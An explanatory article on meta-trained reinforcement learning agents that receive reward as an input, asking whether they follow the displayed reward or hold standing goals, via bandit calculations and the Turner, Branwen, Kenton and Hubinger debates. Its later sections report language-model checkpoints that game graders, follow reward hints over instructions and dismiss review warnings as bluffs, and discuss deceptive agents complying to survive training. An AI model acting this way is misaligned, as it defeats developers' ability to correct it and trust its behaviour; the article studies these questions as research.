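# Do Agents That Receive Reward as an Input Follow the Signal or Hold Goals of Their Own?

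## How a reward signal becomes an input to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to high numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then changes state and produces a reward. A task, whose standard formalization is a Markov decision process (MDP), specifies which states and actions exist, how actions change the state, and what reward each action produces. An episode is one complete run of a task. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's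 weights until the policy achieves a high expected return.

Ordinarily, only the training algorithm uses the reward, to determine which actions to make more likely. The trained policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, takes the current state as input and outputs a probability for each action. If an engineer reversed or switched off the reward of a trained maze-running robot, the robot would run the maze exactly as before, because its network doesn't receive the reward as an input.

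### A policy that reads its own record

Other agents do read it. Their policy takes in the whole record of what has happened so far:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $o$ replaces $s$ because the agent may observe only part of the state. The record of past observations, actions and rewards is the agent's context. The policy's behaviour can change from step to step even when $\theta$ is frozen, because the context keeps growing.

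The two-armed bandit, the simplest test bed in this field, is a task with no state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two arms, and each arm gives rewards at its own unknown rate. If the agent gets 0 from the left arm twice and then 1 from the right arm, a suitable history-conditioned policy will give the right arm a higher probability than it did at the start. With the opposite rewards in its context, the same network would favour the left arm. This is in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent with frozen weights improves at a task by conditioning on past observations, actions and rewards.

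Somebody has to produce weights that behave this way, and that is the job of outer training, a slow process that runs over many tasks. An agent that comes out of it able to learn new tasks in context is a meta-trained agent. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual objective of outer training in roughly this form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,M}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H} G_k\right]\right]$$

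The policy plays a series of episodes in a task $M$ drawn from a distribution of tasks $p(M)$. The objective is the sum of its returns $G_k$ from episode $K$ to the last episode $H$, averaged over many draws. A later $K$ gives the agent more episodes to explore before its returns count.

Beck and colleagues also explain why the agent needs the reward as an input. The agent does not know which task it has been given, and tasks often differ in their reward functions. The task's identity acts like an unobserved part of the environment's state, and the rewards are clues to it. Without those clues, the agent could only choose the behavior that works best on average across tasks.

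### RL²: reinforcement learning all the way through

Two groups worked out nearly the same recipe in 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent neural network, a network that carries an internal state forward from one step to the next. In the version of Duan and colleagues, outer training goes like this:

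1. Draw a task at random and start a trial, meaning a series of episodes on that one task.
2. At every step, feed the network the new state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag for whether the episode has ended.
3. Keep the network's internal state when an episode ends, and wipe it only when the trial ends and a new task begins.
4. Use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that total reward over the whole trial goes up.

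Step 4 affects what the network learns. A reward in the fifth episode counts as much as one in the first (discounting aside), so the network can collect more reward overall by spending early steps finding out what the task is. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the objective implicitly requires this exploration, which nobody programs in. Maximising reward over the trial is equivalent to minimising regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best action.

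The learned algorithms performed well. On bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls, the agent of Duan and colleagues averaged a total reward of 83.5. The Gittins index, a hand-designed method with optimality guarantees in a closely related setting, averaged 82.8, and random choice averaged 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent fell behind, averaging 438.9 to the Gittins index's 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. So the network could represent the better algorithm, but the outer reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

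Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones. It had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though higher than the Gittins index. (These are averages over the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, so a typical run was presumably worse.)

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposes that the internal state of such a network works as a belief about which task the agent is in, and reports several illustrative experiments that support the idea.

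### Algorithm Distillation: copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got in-context reinforcement learning out of pure imitation. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its complete learning history, from early fumbling to competent play. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action in those histories from everything before it. The loss is

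$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $n$ runs over the saved histories and $h_{t-1}$ is the record of observations, actions and rewards up to the previous step. Finally they put the transformer, weights frozen, into new tasks with an empty context and let it fill the context with its own experience.

Algorithm distillation works because the source algorithm improves over each training history. To predict the learner's next action, the transformer has to infer how good the learner currently is and how it is about to improve. When Laskin and colleagues trained a model only on expert play, which shows no improvement, it mostly failed to learn in context. The context also had to be long enough to show improvement, and near-optimal learning required around two to four episodes.

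Dark Room, one of the test tasks, illustrates what these agents do. The agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid, observes its own coordinates, and has 20 steps per episode. One unmarked cell is the goal, and the agent can identify it only by its reward of 1, since every other cell gives 0. The transformer wandered in early episodes and went to the goal in later ones. It learned faster than the algorithm it had copied and eventually matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps.

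### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: copying an oracle

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learning histories and trained on answers. For each training example they drew a task, collected a dataset $D$ of interactions with it (random play will do), picked a query state $s$, and attached as a label the best action $a^\star$ in that state. The label comes from an oracle that knows the task. In their bandit experiments the tasks had five arms with average payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and since the experimenters had set those payoffs themselves, they could just read off the best arm. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, learns to guess the label from growing prefixes $D_j$ of the dataset:

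$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s, D_j\big)\right]$$

The model that minimises this loss assigns each action the probability that it is the best one, given the record so far. At the start of a new task the record is empty and the probabilities are spread out, so an agent that samples its actions from them will try many arms. As rewards come in, the probabilities concentrate and the agent tries fewer arms. DPT therefore explores even though its training contains no exploration objective, and its regret on bandits was similar to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In a 10-by-10 version of Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave it records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, and it achieved an average return of 61.5. If the record contained a visit to the goal, DPT went straight to the goal.

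Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling, if the trained model fits its training distribution exactly. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of a wider scheme, in which one algorithm collects the context and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to copy.

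Algorithm Distillation and DPT train the network to predict actions accurately, not to maximise reward. In both losses, reward appears only as an input on which the prediction is conditioned. Relabelling DPT's training set with the worst arm in place of the best would produce an agent that uses the rewards it observes to pick the worst arm. These agents seek reward because of the actions they are trained to imitate. In RL², by contrast, outer training directly reinforces behaviour that earned reward. Any argument that a system will care about reward because training rewarded it therefore applies to RL² agents, but needs at least one more step for the other two.

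### The field in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats in-context improvement as the field's defining sign, meaning that performance rises as the context fills with information about the task. The largest demonstration on control tasks covered here is *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), which scaled DPT to 928 million parameters and 209 training tasks in ten domains, from robot hands to building ventilation. On unseen tasks in four of those domains, the model reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's normalised score. Its context included expert demonstrations, so those scores reflect copying at least as much as learning from reward. The RL² approach has also been applied to language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains them on return across several episodes and has them adapt through written self-reflection.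 *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests on others, such as Mastermind, while *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward of the final episode as the objective. For environments that change while the agent is running, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) finds no shared reporting standard and argues that average return is too coarse a measure.

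### Displayed reward and scored reward

In the setup of Wang and colleagues, the network receives the reward as an input, and the outer algorithm uses the same reward to tune the network's weights. These two copies of the reward are identical during outer training but can differ afterward, so they need separate names. The displayed reward is the value the agent sees in its context. The scored reward is the value people use to judge the agent's performance, whether or not the agent sees it.

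Suppose a bandit's left arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and its right arm pays 1 with probability 0.1, and both pay 0 otherwise. An experimenter filters a trained agent's input so that every payout of 1 appears as 0 and every 0 as 1. If the agent pulls the left arm 100 times, its scored reward, which counts the actual payouts, will be about 90, and its displayed reward, which counts what the filter shows, will be about 10. If it pulls the right arm 100 times, the totals swap. The agent can't distinguish this task from an unfiltered bandit whose right arm pays more often. An agent that has learned to learn from its rewards should therefore move to the right arm, and its scored reward will then be very low.

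### Two readings of the same trained agent

A meta-trained agent can be described as reward-following or as having a standing goal. A reward-following agent changes its behaviour to suit the displayed reward when somebody changes that reward after training. An agent with a standing goal keeps pursuing an outcome even when the displayed reward no longer favours it.

Imagine a variant of Dark Room in which a lamp always stands on the goal cell. After outer training, the agent reliably walks to the lamp. It may be going where the reward has been, or it may be going to lamps. Suppose the displayed reward is then changed to 1 in an empty corner and 0 at the lamp. Once the agent has found both places, it will end up in the corner if it follows reward, but keep visiting the lamp if it has a standing goal of reaching lamps.

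Something similar happens in agents without any in-context learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that trained with a coin in a fixed place. When the coin was moved, the agent skilfully made its way to the wrong position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the more general point that several goals can be consistent with the same training behaviour, and that the difference appears only in new situations. If an agent reads its reward, the displayed reward is another goal that could fit its training behaviour.

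Ordinary performance cannot distinguish a policy that follows the displayed reward from one that pursues lamps if both act alike in every context that outer training produces. The two policies have equal expected returns and equal losses under Algorithm Distillation or DPT, so outer training does not favour either, except to the extent that the network architecture or the optimiser makes one easier to learn. Testing on new tasks from the same distribution does not help, because the lamp is on the goal in those tasks too.

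An agent's sensitivity to the displayed reward does not settle whether reward is its goal. Run and Ding propose a counterfactual check for in-context learning, which holds the observation fixed, swaps the context, and tests whether the policy changes in the direction the new context supports. An agent with a standing goal could pass this check by using rewards as evidence of where to find what it is seeking. Researchers still disagree about whether reward is the goal of these agents or only evidence.

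There is direct evidence that agents with similar scores can process their inputs differently. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained DPT models behave like the posterior samplers described in the theory, in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* The order of past pulls on a bandit doesn't matter to a true posterior sampler, so shuffling the record should not change its action probabilities. Shuffling systematically shifted the action probabilities of DPT and two variants of it, even where the models' decision performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling.

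An early result from Laskin and colleagues comes closer to separating the two readings. They trained agents on ten-armed bandits in which the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward 95% of the time, then tested them with the even arms favoured instead. Algorithm Distillation adapted and did nearly as well as UCB, which looks like reward-following. RL² did not, and its low score could mean either that it still preferred odd arms or that it had lost its ability to learn on unfamiliar tasks.

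The more direct approach is to interfere with the displayed reward. Reward removal means deleting the reward, masking it or setting it to zero. Reward corruption means reversing it, randomising it or letting an attacker choose it, as was done with DPT. Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit agent, left the other inputs in place, and found that it performed at chance level. But on a bandit with independent arms, the rewards are the only evidence of which arm is better, so any agent would perform at chance without them, whatever its goal. Removal can reveal a standing goal only in a task where the agent has other information to guide its choices.

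## The switching bandit: is the reward the agent's goal or its evidence?

Much of the argument over whether trained agents pursue reward goes back to *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner claimed that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce policies that try to get reward. Training uses reward to change the network, but that doesn't settle whether the changed network aims at reward, and Turner expects that it mostly won't.

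He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably picks "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". In his example the task is eating pizza, so a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The definition is only about choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward in its network or searching for ways to get more.

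### Why training might not produce reward optimizers

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations in the robot's network that produced its recent actions, making those actions more likely in similar situations. At that stage, those computations deal with trash, bins and arm movements. Later the robot may work out that the button reinforces its behaviour. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, given that training has never strengthened a tendency to act to get reinforcement.

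He answers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as hard for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who mostly want other things. An agent that already cares about binning trash also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the agent care about something else.

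Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks they don't apply to realistic agents. The theorems assume the agent explores enough to find every large reward, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The selection argument seems right, but as with the lamp on the goal cell, equal scores don't favour either goal. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that the robot's network contains no computations about reward for training to strengthen. That is plausible for a robot that never receives its reward as an input, but false of a meta-trained agent, which has to process its reward at every step to do well.

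Turner partly anticipated this case when he allowed that, with a broad curriculum, many tasks might together reinforce computations about reward, while each task reinforced its own specialised computations only in its own narrow setting. Outer training over many tasks is close to this, since what earns reward changes from task to task but the agent always receives reward as an input. Turner also noted that such a curriculum selects equally for agents that just do the rewarded activities.

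In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These algorithms raise the probability of actions that were followed by high reward, without learning a model of the environment or planning with one.

### The same bandit with and without a memory

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, replied that the claim fails even with that restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself runs a quite different algorithm.

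In his example, REINFORCE trains two networks on a two-armed bandit. The first network has no input and only outputs a choice of arm. The left arm gives a reward of 1, so the network learns to pull left. Training then stops and the two arms' rewards swap. The network keeps pulling left indefinitely, and if training resumes, it unlearns the habit slowly. The second network is recurrent and receives its history of rewards. After the swap, it pulls the old arm a few times, say five, gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other arm while its weights stay frozen.

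Branwen thinks the second network has learned something equivalent to a Bayesian model of the bandit. That model starts with a small prior probability that the arms have just swapped, and five zeros are enough evidence to overcome it. REINFORCE itself contains no concept of an environment, but in his view it has produced an algorithm that targets reward.

The example is a thought experiment, but the RL² agents of Duan, Wang and their colleagues adapted to new bandits in much the same way, with their weights frozen. Such a network won't necessarily adapt to every swap. When Laskin and colleagues moved the better payoffs from odd-numbered to even-numbered arms, their RL² agent did badly.

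Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already commented that experiments of this kind were unsurprising. According to elementary theory, the best policy for an agent that can't observe which arm is good depends on its past rewards, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that works will find such a policy. Shah was happy for people to call this a learned learning algorithm, but he thought good bandit play was almost no evidence that the network's weights encode a search over possible actions.

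Shah's point also makes the contrast between the two networks less significant. The first network could not have adapted whatever its goal was, because it received no information about the swap. The second network's behavior shows that it uses its rewards, but not what it uses them for.

### How many zeros it takes

The calculation that such a network would have to approximate is short. Let the good arm pay 1 with probability 0.8 and the bad arm with probability 0.2, and let the agent be 99% sure that the left arm is the good one. Its odds are 99 to 1. A zero from the left arm has probability 0.2 if the arm is good and 0.8 if it is bad, so by Bayes' rule each zero divides the odds by 4. After $n$ zeros in a row they are

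$$O_n = 99 \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^n = \frac{99}{4^n}$$

After three zeros the odds are still about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the left arm. After the fourth they drop to 0.39 to 1, a 28% probability that the left arm is the good one, and the agent switches. A pull of either arm is equally informative about which one is good, so the agent gains nothing extra by exploring, and the best policy is to pull the arm that currently looks better.

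The 99% figure depends on how often the arms swapped during outer training. If they never swapped, the agent could become almost certain which arm was better. A hundred pulls of the good arm would give it about 60 more ones than zeros, and it would then take about 60 zeros in a row to make it switch arms. If the arms swap with a 1% chance before each pull, the agent's confidence levels off at just under 99%, however long the winning run. So the agent in Branwen's example would switch arms quickly only if it had seen swaps during outer training.

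Now let the displayed reward differ from the payout. Suppose each displayed value is flipped with probability $f$, outer training includes the flips, and the scored reward counts the real payouts. A displayed zero then has probability $0.2 + 0.6f$ on the good arm and $0.8 - 0.6f$ on the bad one, so it multiplies the odds against the arm by

$$\lambda(f) = \frac{0.8 - 0.6f}{0.2 + 0.6f}$$

| Displays flipped | Chance of a displayed 0, good arm | Chance of a displayed 0, bad arm | Factor against the arm per displayed 0 | Run that makes a 99%-sure agent leave |
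|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 zeros |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.13 | 7 zeros |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 20 zeros |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | none |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 7 ones |

At 40% the agent stays with an arm through 19 displayed zeros and leaves on the twentieth. This is the correct response to such a poor signal, though it looks stubborn. At 80% a displayed zero is evidence in favour of the arm, so the agent stays with an arm that shows mostly zeros and leaves an arm that shows seven ones in a row. Its real payouts are as high as the signal allows, but an observer who saw only the displayed rewards would conclude that it was avoiding reward. Training on corrupted rewards is also a practical technique, which researchers have applied to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

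Some evidence suggests that trained networks approximate this calculation. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, treat meta-learning with memory as a way of compiling Bayesian inference into a network. In their account, the network's memory tracks sufficient statistics, meaning a summary of the record that keeps everything relevant to the inference. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on prediction and bandit tasks. Their trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. The match isn't universal, since shuffling the record changed the choices of the DPT models that Chen and colleagues examined.

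### Two agents that pull the same arms

All of this leaves open what the agent is maximising. Write $d$ for the displayed reward, $r$ for the real payout and $h$ for the record so far. Two different agents could be running the Bayesian calculation:

$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[d \mid a, h] \qquad a_{\text{evidence}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, h]$$

The first agent pursues the displayed reward, while the second pursues the payout and uses the displayed reward only as evidence about which arm pays. If the displayed reward equals the payout at every step ($d = r$), the agents make the same choices and earn the same scores throughout outer training.

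A moderate amount of corruption doesn't separate them either. With flips at rate $f$, the expected displayed reward of an arm is

$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid a, h] = f + (1 - 2f)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid a, h]$$

Below $f = 0.5$, the chance that an arm displays a 1 rises with its expected payout, so both agents rank the arms identically. At 40% corruption, both wait for 20 zeros. Above $f = 0.5$, the agent that pursues displayed reward ranks the arms in the opposite order. At 80%, it would settle on the bad arm, which shows a 1 on 68% of pulls, while the agent that pursues payouts would settle on the good arm. If outer training scores agents on real payouts when the displays are usually false, it will weed out the agent that pursues displayed reward.

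Reversing the display without warning after honest training doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues the displayed reward from one that pursues payouts. Both will move to the arm that now shows ones, the payout-pursuing agent because it has learned that ones mean payouts. The test therefore counts both as reward-following, though only the first has the displayed reward as its goal.

Turner's pizza choice runs into the same difficulty. Under a reversed display, an honestly trained agent reliably ends up with reward on the screen and few payouts, so it literally fits his definition of a reward optimizer. But if the agent is pursuing payouts, it got this result because the display misled it, not because it chose reward over pizza. The definition is presumably meant for an agent that can tell the two options apart, and the agent in a plain bandit can't.

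An experimenter can distinguish the two readings only if the agent has another source of information about the change. Branwen mentions one possibility, an extra input showing which arm pays. The network would learn to use this input, and could then switch arms after a swap without first receiving a reward of zero. The experimenter could use such an input to tell the agent about a change in the reward before it acts, as a test proposed by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger requires.

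### A rule that only counts

The weak form of Branwen's claim is that a model-free outer algorithm can produce a network that plans to maximise reward, so we can't infer from the algorithm alone that a network doesn't. This seems correct, and it counts against any general conclusion drawn from the use of REINFORCE or PPO. The strong form is that the recurrent network in his example is such a planner and has reward as its target.

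He supplied the best reason to doubt the strong form himself. Planning is expensive, he remarked, so once the network has solved the switching bandit, one could throw it away and substitute a cheap rule: keep the last arm if the rewards add up to more than five, and otherwise change. (The rewards have to be recent ones, since a running total of zeros and ones never falls.)

For the bandit with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2, the simple rule can be a counter that starts at zero. It goes up by 1 when the left arm shows a 1 or the right arm shows a 0, and down by 1 otherwise. The agent pulls left if the counter is positive and right if it is negative. If the agent starts with even odds on which arm is better and the arms never swap, each observation multiplies or divides the odds in favor of the left arm by 4, so the odds equal 4 raised to the counter. The counter therefore chooses the same arm as the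 full Bayesian agent after every possible record, except in ties. Capping the counter a few steps either side of zero lets it handle swaps reasonably well.

So a network's behaviour on this bandit can't show that it represents reward and maximises it. Mikulik and colleagues' findings can't settle the question for such a simple task, because the counter is itself an implementation of the Bayes-optimal agent. This probably wouldn't trouble Branwen, who thinks planners and simple rules turn into each other all the time. In his account the planner comes first, but outer training can produce a counter without first producing a planner, and a counter looks easier to learn.

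The strong claim is more plausible in richer tasks, where a rule of thumb would have to cover too many cases. In Branwen's illustration, a person who hears that the cheese has moved can walk straight to the new place, whereas a creature of habit has to go to the old one and find nothing there a few times. Turner later drew a similar distinction, agreeing that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from explicit search against an explicit reward criterion. Finding out whether a given meta-trained network does this would require examining its internals, or its behaviour in situations much richer than a two-armed bandit.

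### Is following a signal a goal?

One might reply that anything that tracks a signal this flexibly has the goal of getting it, whatever its inner workings. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this reply precise by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If somebody changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows, it will choose left. This sensitivity makes it an agent with cheese as its objective. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change shape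 if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails the test too. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would keep operating the same way, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most trained policies. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

Meta-trained agents are an exception to that generalisation. Branwen's first network behaves like the thermostat, but his second changes arms with its weights frozen, so it passes without further training. Its choice of arm adapts by the standard of Kenton and colleagues, who let the mouse learn from earlier episodes and look at the behaviour it settles into. This holds even if the network's policy, understood as the full mapping from records to actions, never changed. The one-number counter also passes,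 which indicates that the test is easy to pass.

The framework also has a test for what an agent values for its own sake. The experimenter changes how a variable behaves, cuts off its effects on everything downstream, and checks whether the agent still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

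In the bandit, the choice of arm affects the payout, which in turn affects the display. The agent doesn't react when an experimenter swaps the payouts and holds the display constant, but it changes arms when the experimenter reverses the display and leaves the payouts alone. Taken at face value, these results mean that the agent values the displayed reward for its own sake and the payout only as a means to it.

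However, the test assumes that the agent knows about each intervention. An agent that gets all its information from the display can't detect a swap that leaves the display unchanged, so its indifference shows only what it can perceive. If it learned of both interventions through a second input, an agent that pursued payouts would follow the swap and ignore the reversed display.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the display, and the display is in fact accurate, the same procedure identifies the payout as the agent's objective. They give a comparable example from ordinary reinforcement learning, an actor-critic system, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts their reward. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor whose objective is a high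 rating from the critic and a critic whose objective is accurate prediction. A coarser model contains a single agent that acts to influence the reward.

Pursuing whatever is signalled therefore counts as having a goal under the causal criterion. The goal is minimal, because whoever controls the display decides what the agent will do to satisfy it. A standing goal would have to persist when the display changes, which the criterion doesn't require.

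### Reward as evidence in language models

Language models can represent reward without receiving it as a number at each step, because they have read about it. Turner has since said that he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser.

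*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking, which it defines as how much a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards causally affect its behaviour. The grader is whatever scores the model's output. If a model writes code in a certain style after learning that graders reward it, the model's goal may be the reward. The model may also have inferred that users like that style, in which case it treats the grader's preference only as evidence of what users prefer.

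To rule this out, they set the grader against another authority, such as the user or the developer. They fine-tune one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards a feature $f$ and the other authority wants its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences exchanged. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

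Here $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's. If a model used the grader only as evidence of what users want, the grader's preference should have little effect once the documents state the users' wishes. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The grader gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The method also gave the expected result for a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one coding feature, that model's gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

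These results weaken the claim that the late checkpoints treat the grader only as evidence of what people want. They don't establish that reward is the final goal, and the definition is meant to leave that open. A model that satisfied its grader only to avoid modification, and so protect another objective, could show just as large a gap.

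## Changing the reward after training: a proposed test and two experiments

Evan Hubinger's test dates from 2019, three years before Turner's essay. It comes from *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of ideas that Hubinger wrote up as part of his research at OpenAI. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to have the goal that its training rewarded. He called the proposal "reward side-channels", and it works like this:

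1. Train an agent with reinforcement learning, and include the reward from the previous step in what it observes.
2. After training, alter the displayed reward.
3. Measure how far the agent keeps optimising the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one.

Hubinger suggests giving the agent a network with memory, so that it can keep track of its reward over several steps. He also asks for two comparison agents. One never receives its reward as an input, so any goal it has must concern other things it can observe. It provides a baseline for what training alone produces. The other sees the reward for each available action before it acts. On a bandit, this agent would see "left 1, right 0" and could pull left without exploration or memory. If an experimenter changes those numbers, it sees the new values before its next choice, whereas an agent that sees only its previous reward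 has to act before it can detect the change. Comparing these two agents would help to distinguish an agent that won't switch from one that is slow to detect the change.

He also suggests that the experimenter could add noise to the displayed reward or make the agent work to obtain it. The display could also show a function of the reward, such as the output of a randomly initialised neural network, so that the agent has to learn what the numbers mean.

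A brief literature search found no published run of this test. The best available evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Where the goal is kept

Hubinger wanted to know whether trained systems keep their goals in their weights or refer to something in their environment. He distinguishes three cases from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote. In internalisation, training writes the goal directly into the weights, so an agent trained to collect hearts values hearts. In corrigible modelling, the agent builds a model of the world, and training makes its objective point to something in that model, such as what humans value. The agent's behaviour changes when what its objective points to changes. In deceptive modelling, the agent has some other goal, but it works out what training rewards and complies to survive training.

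For pure internalisation, he predicts that the agent will do badly on the new reward and either well or badly on the old one. For pure modelling, he predicts that it will do well on the new reward and badly on the old one. He makes no separate prediction for deceptive modelling.

By itself, the test probably can't detect deceptive modelling. A deceptive agent that thought training might still be under way would pursue the altered reward, just as a corrigible one would. If it thought training was over, it would pursue its own goal, and its scores would depend on that goal and might well look like internalisation. An experimenter could try to separate the cases by giving the agent evidence that training is over and checking whether it stops following the display, but this works only if the agent believes the evidence.

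The difficulty matters for language models because they have a concept of being in training, which small agents in gridworlds presumably lack. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts that pair a direct instruction with a conflicting hint that an odd number will earn reward. A late checkpoint of a model in capabilities-focused reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It also followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but not when the prompt called the same quantity a cost or a loss. Some of this behaviour persisted even when the prompt warned that a human would review the model's reasoning after any violation, and the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

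In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such a blatant hack, because it reveals misalignment that developers can easily train away. One of the researchers replied that such a model could correctly expect to get away with it, since misbehaviour this minor rarely leads to heavy retraining. He thought nobody could yet tell whether this model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. He seems right to treat the question as open, because the reader's argument depends on a guess about what the model expects its developers to do.

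Even if an agent isn't being deceptive, it may succeed on the new reward either because it follows the displayed reward itself or because it uses that reward only as evidence of real payouts. A failure to switch is easier to interpret, provided the agent keeps acting competently. Both experiments below include such a failure.

### Hearts and traps

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to Hubinger's test while investigating why recurrent meta-trained agents generalise worse than learning algorithms designed by people. In their gridworld, each episode starts with the agent, a heart and a trap at random positions. Collecting the heart gives a reward of 1, collecting the trap gives −1, and everything else gives 0. The agent sees its own position and those of the two objects, with a separate input channel for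 each kind of object. It also receives its previous action and reward. Its memory persists across the many episodes in a lifetime of 500 steps. The rewards for hearts and traps stay the same throughout outer training.

They compared two architectures. The ordinary one, which they call a MetaRNN, is an RL²-type recurrent network. Each input has its own weights, so outer training can give the heart and trap channels different roles.

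The symmetric learning agent, or SymLA, makes that impossible. It replaces every connection in a simple network with a tiny recurrent network that has its own memory $h_{ij}$, where $i$ is an input and $j$ an output. At each step the memories update by the same rule:

$$h_{ij} \leftarrow f_\theta\big(h_{ij},\; o_i,\; u_j,\; r_{t-1},\; m_i,\; m_j\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is one component of the observation, $u_j$ records whether the agent just took action $j$, $r_{t-1}$ is the displayed reward, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are messages passed inside the network. The weights $\theta$ are the same for every $i$ and $j$. Outer training can therefore shape a general rule for learning from rewards, but it can't store the fact that hearts are good, which SymLA has to learn again in every lifetime.

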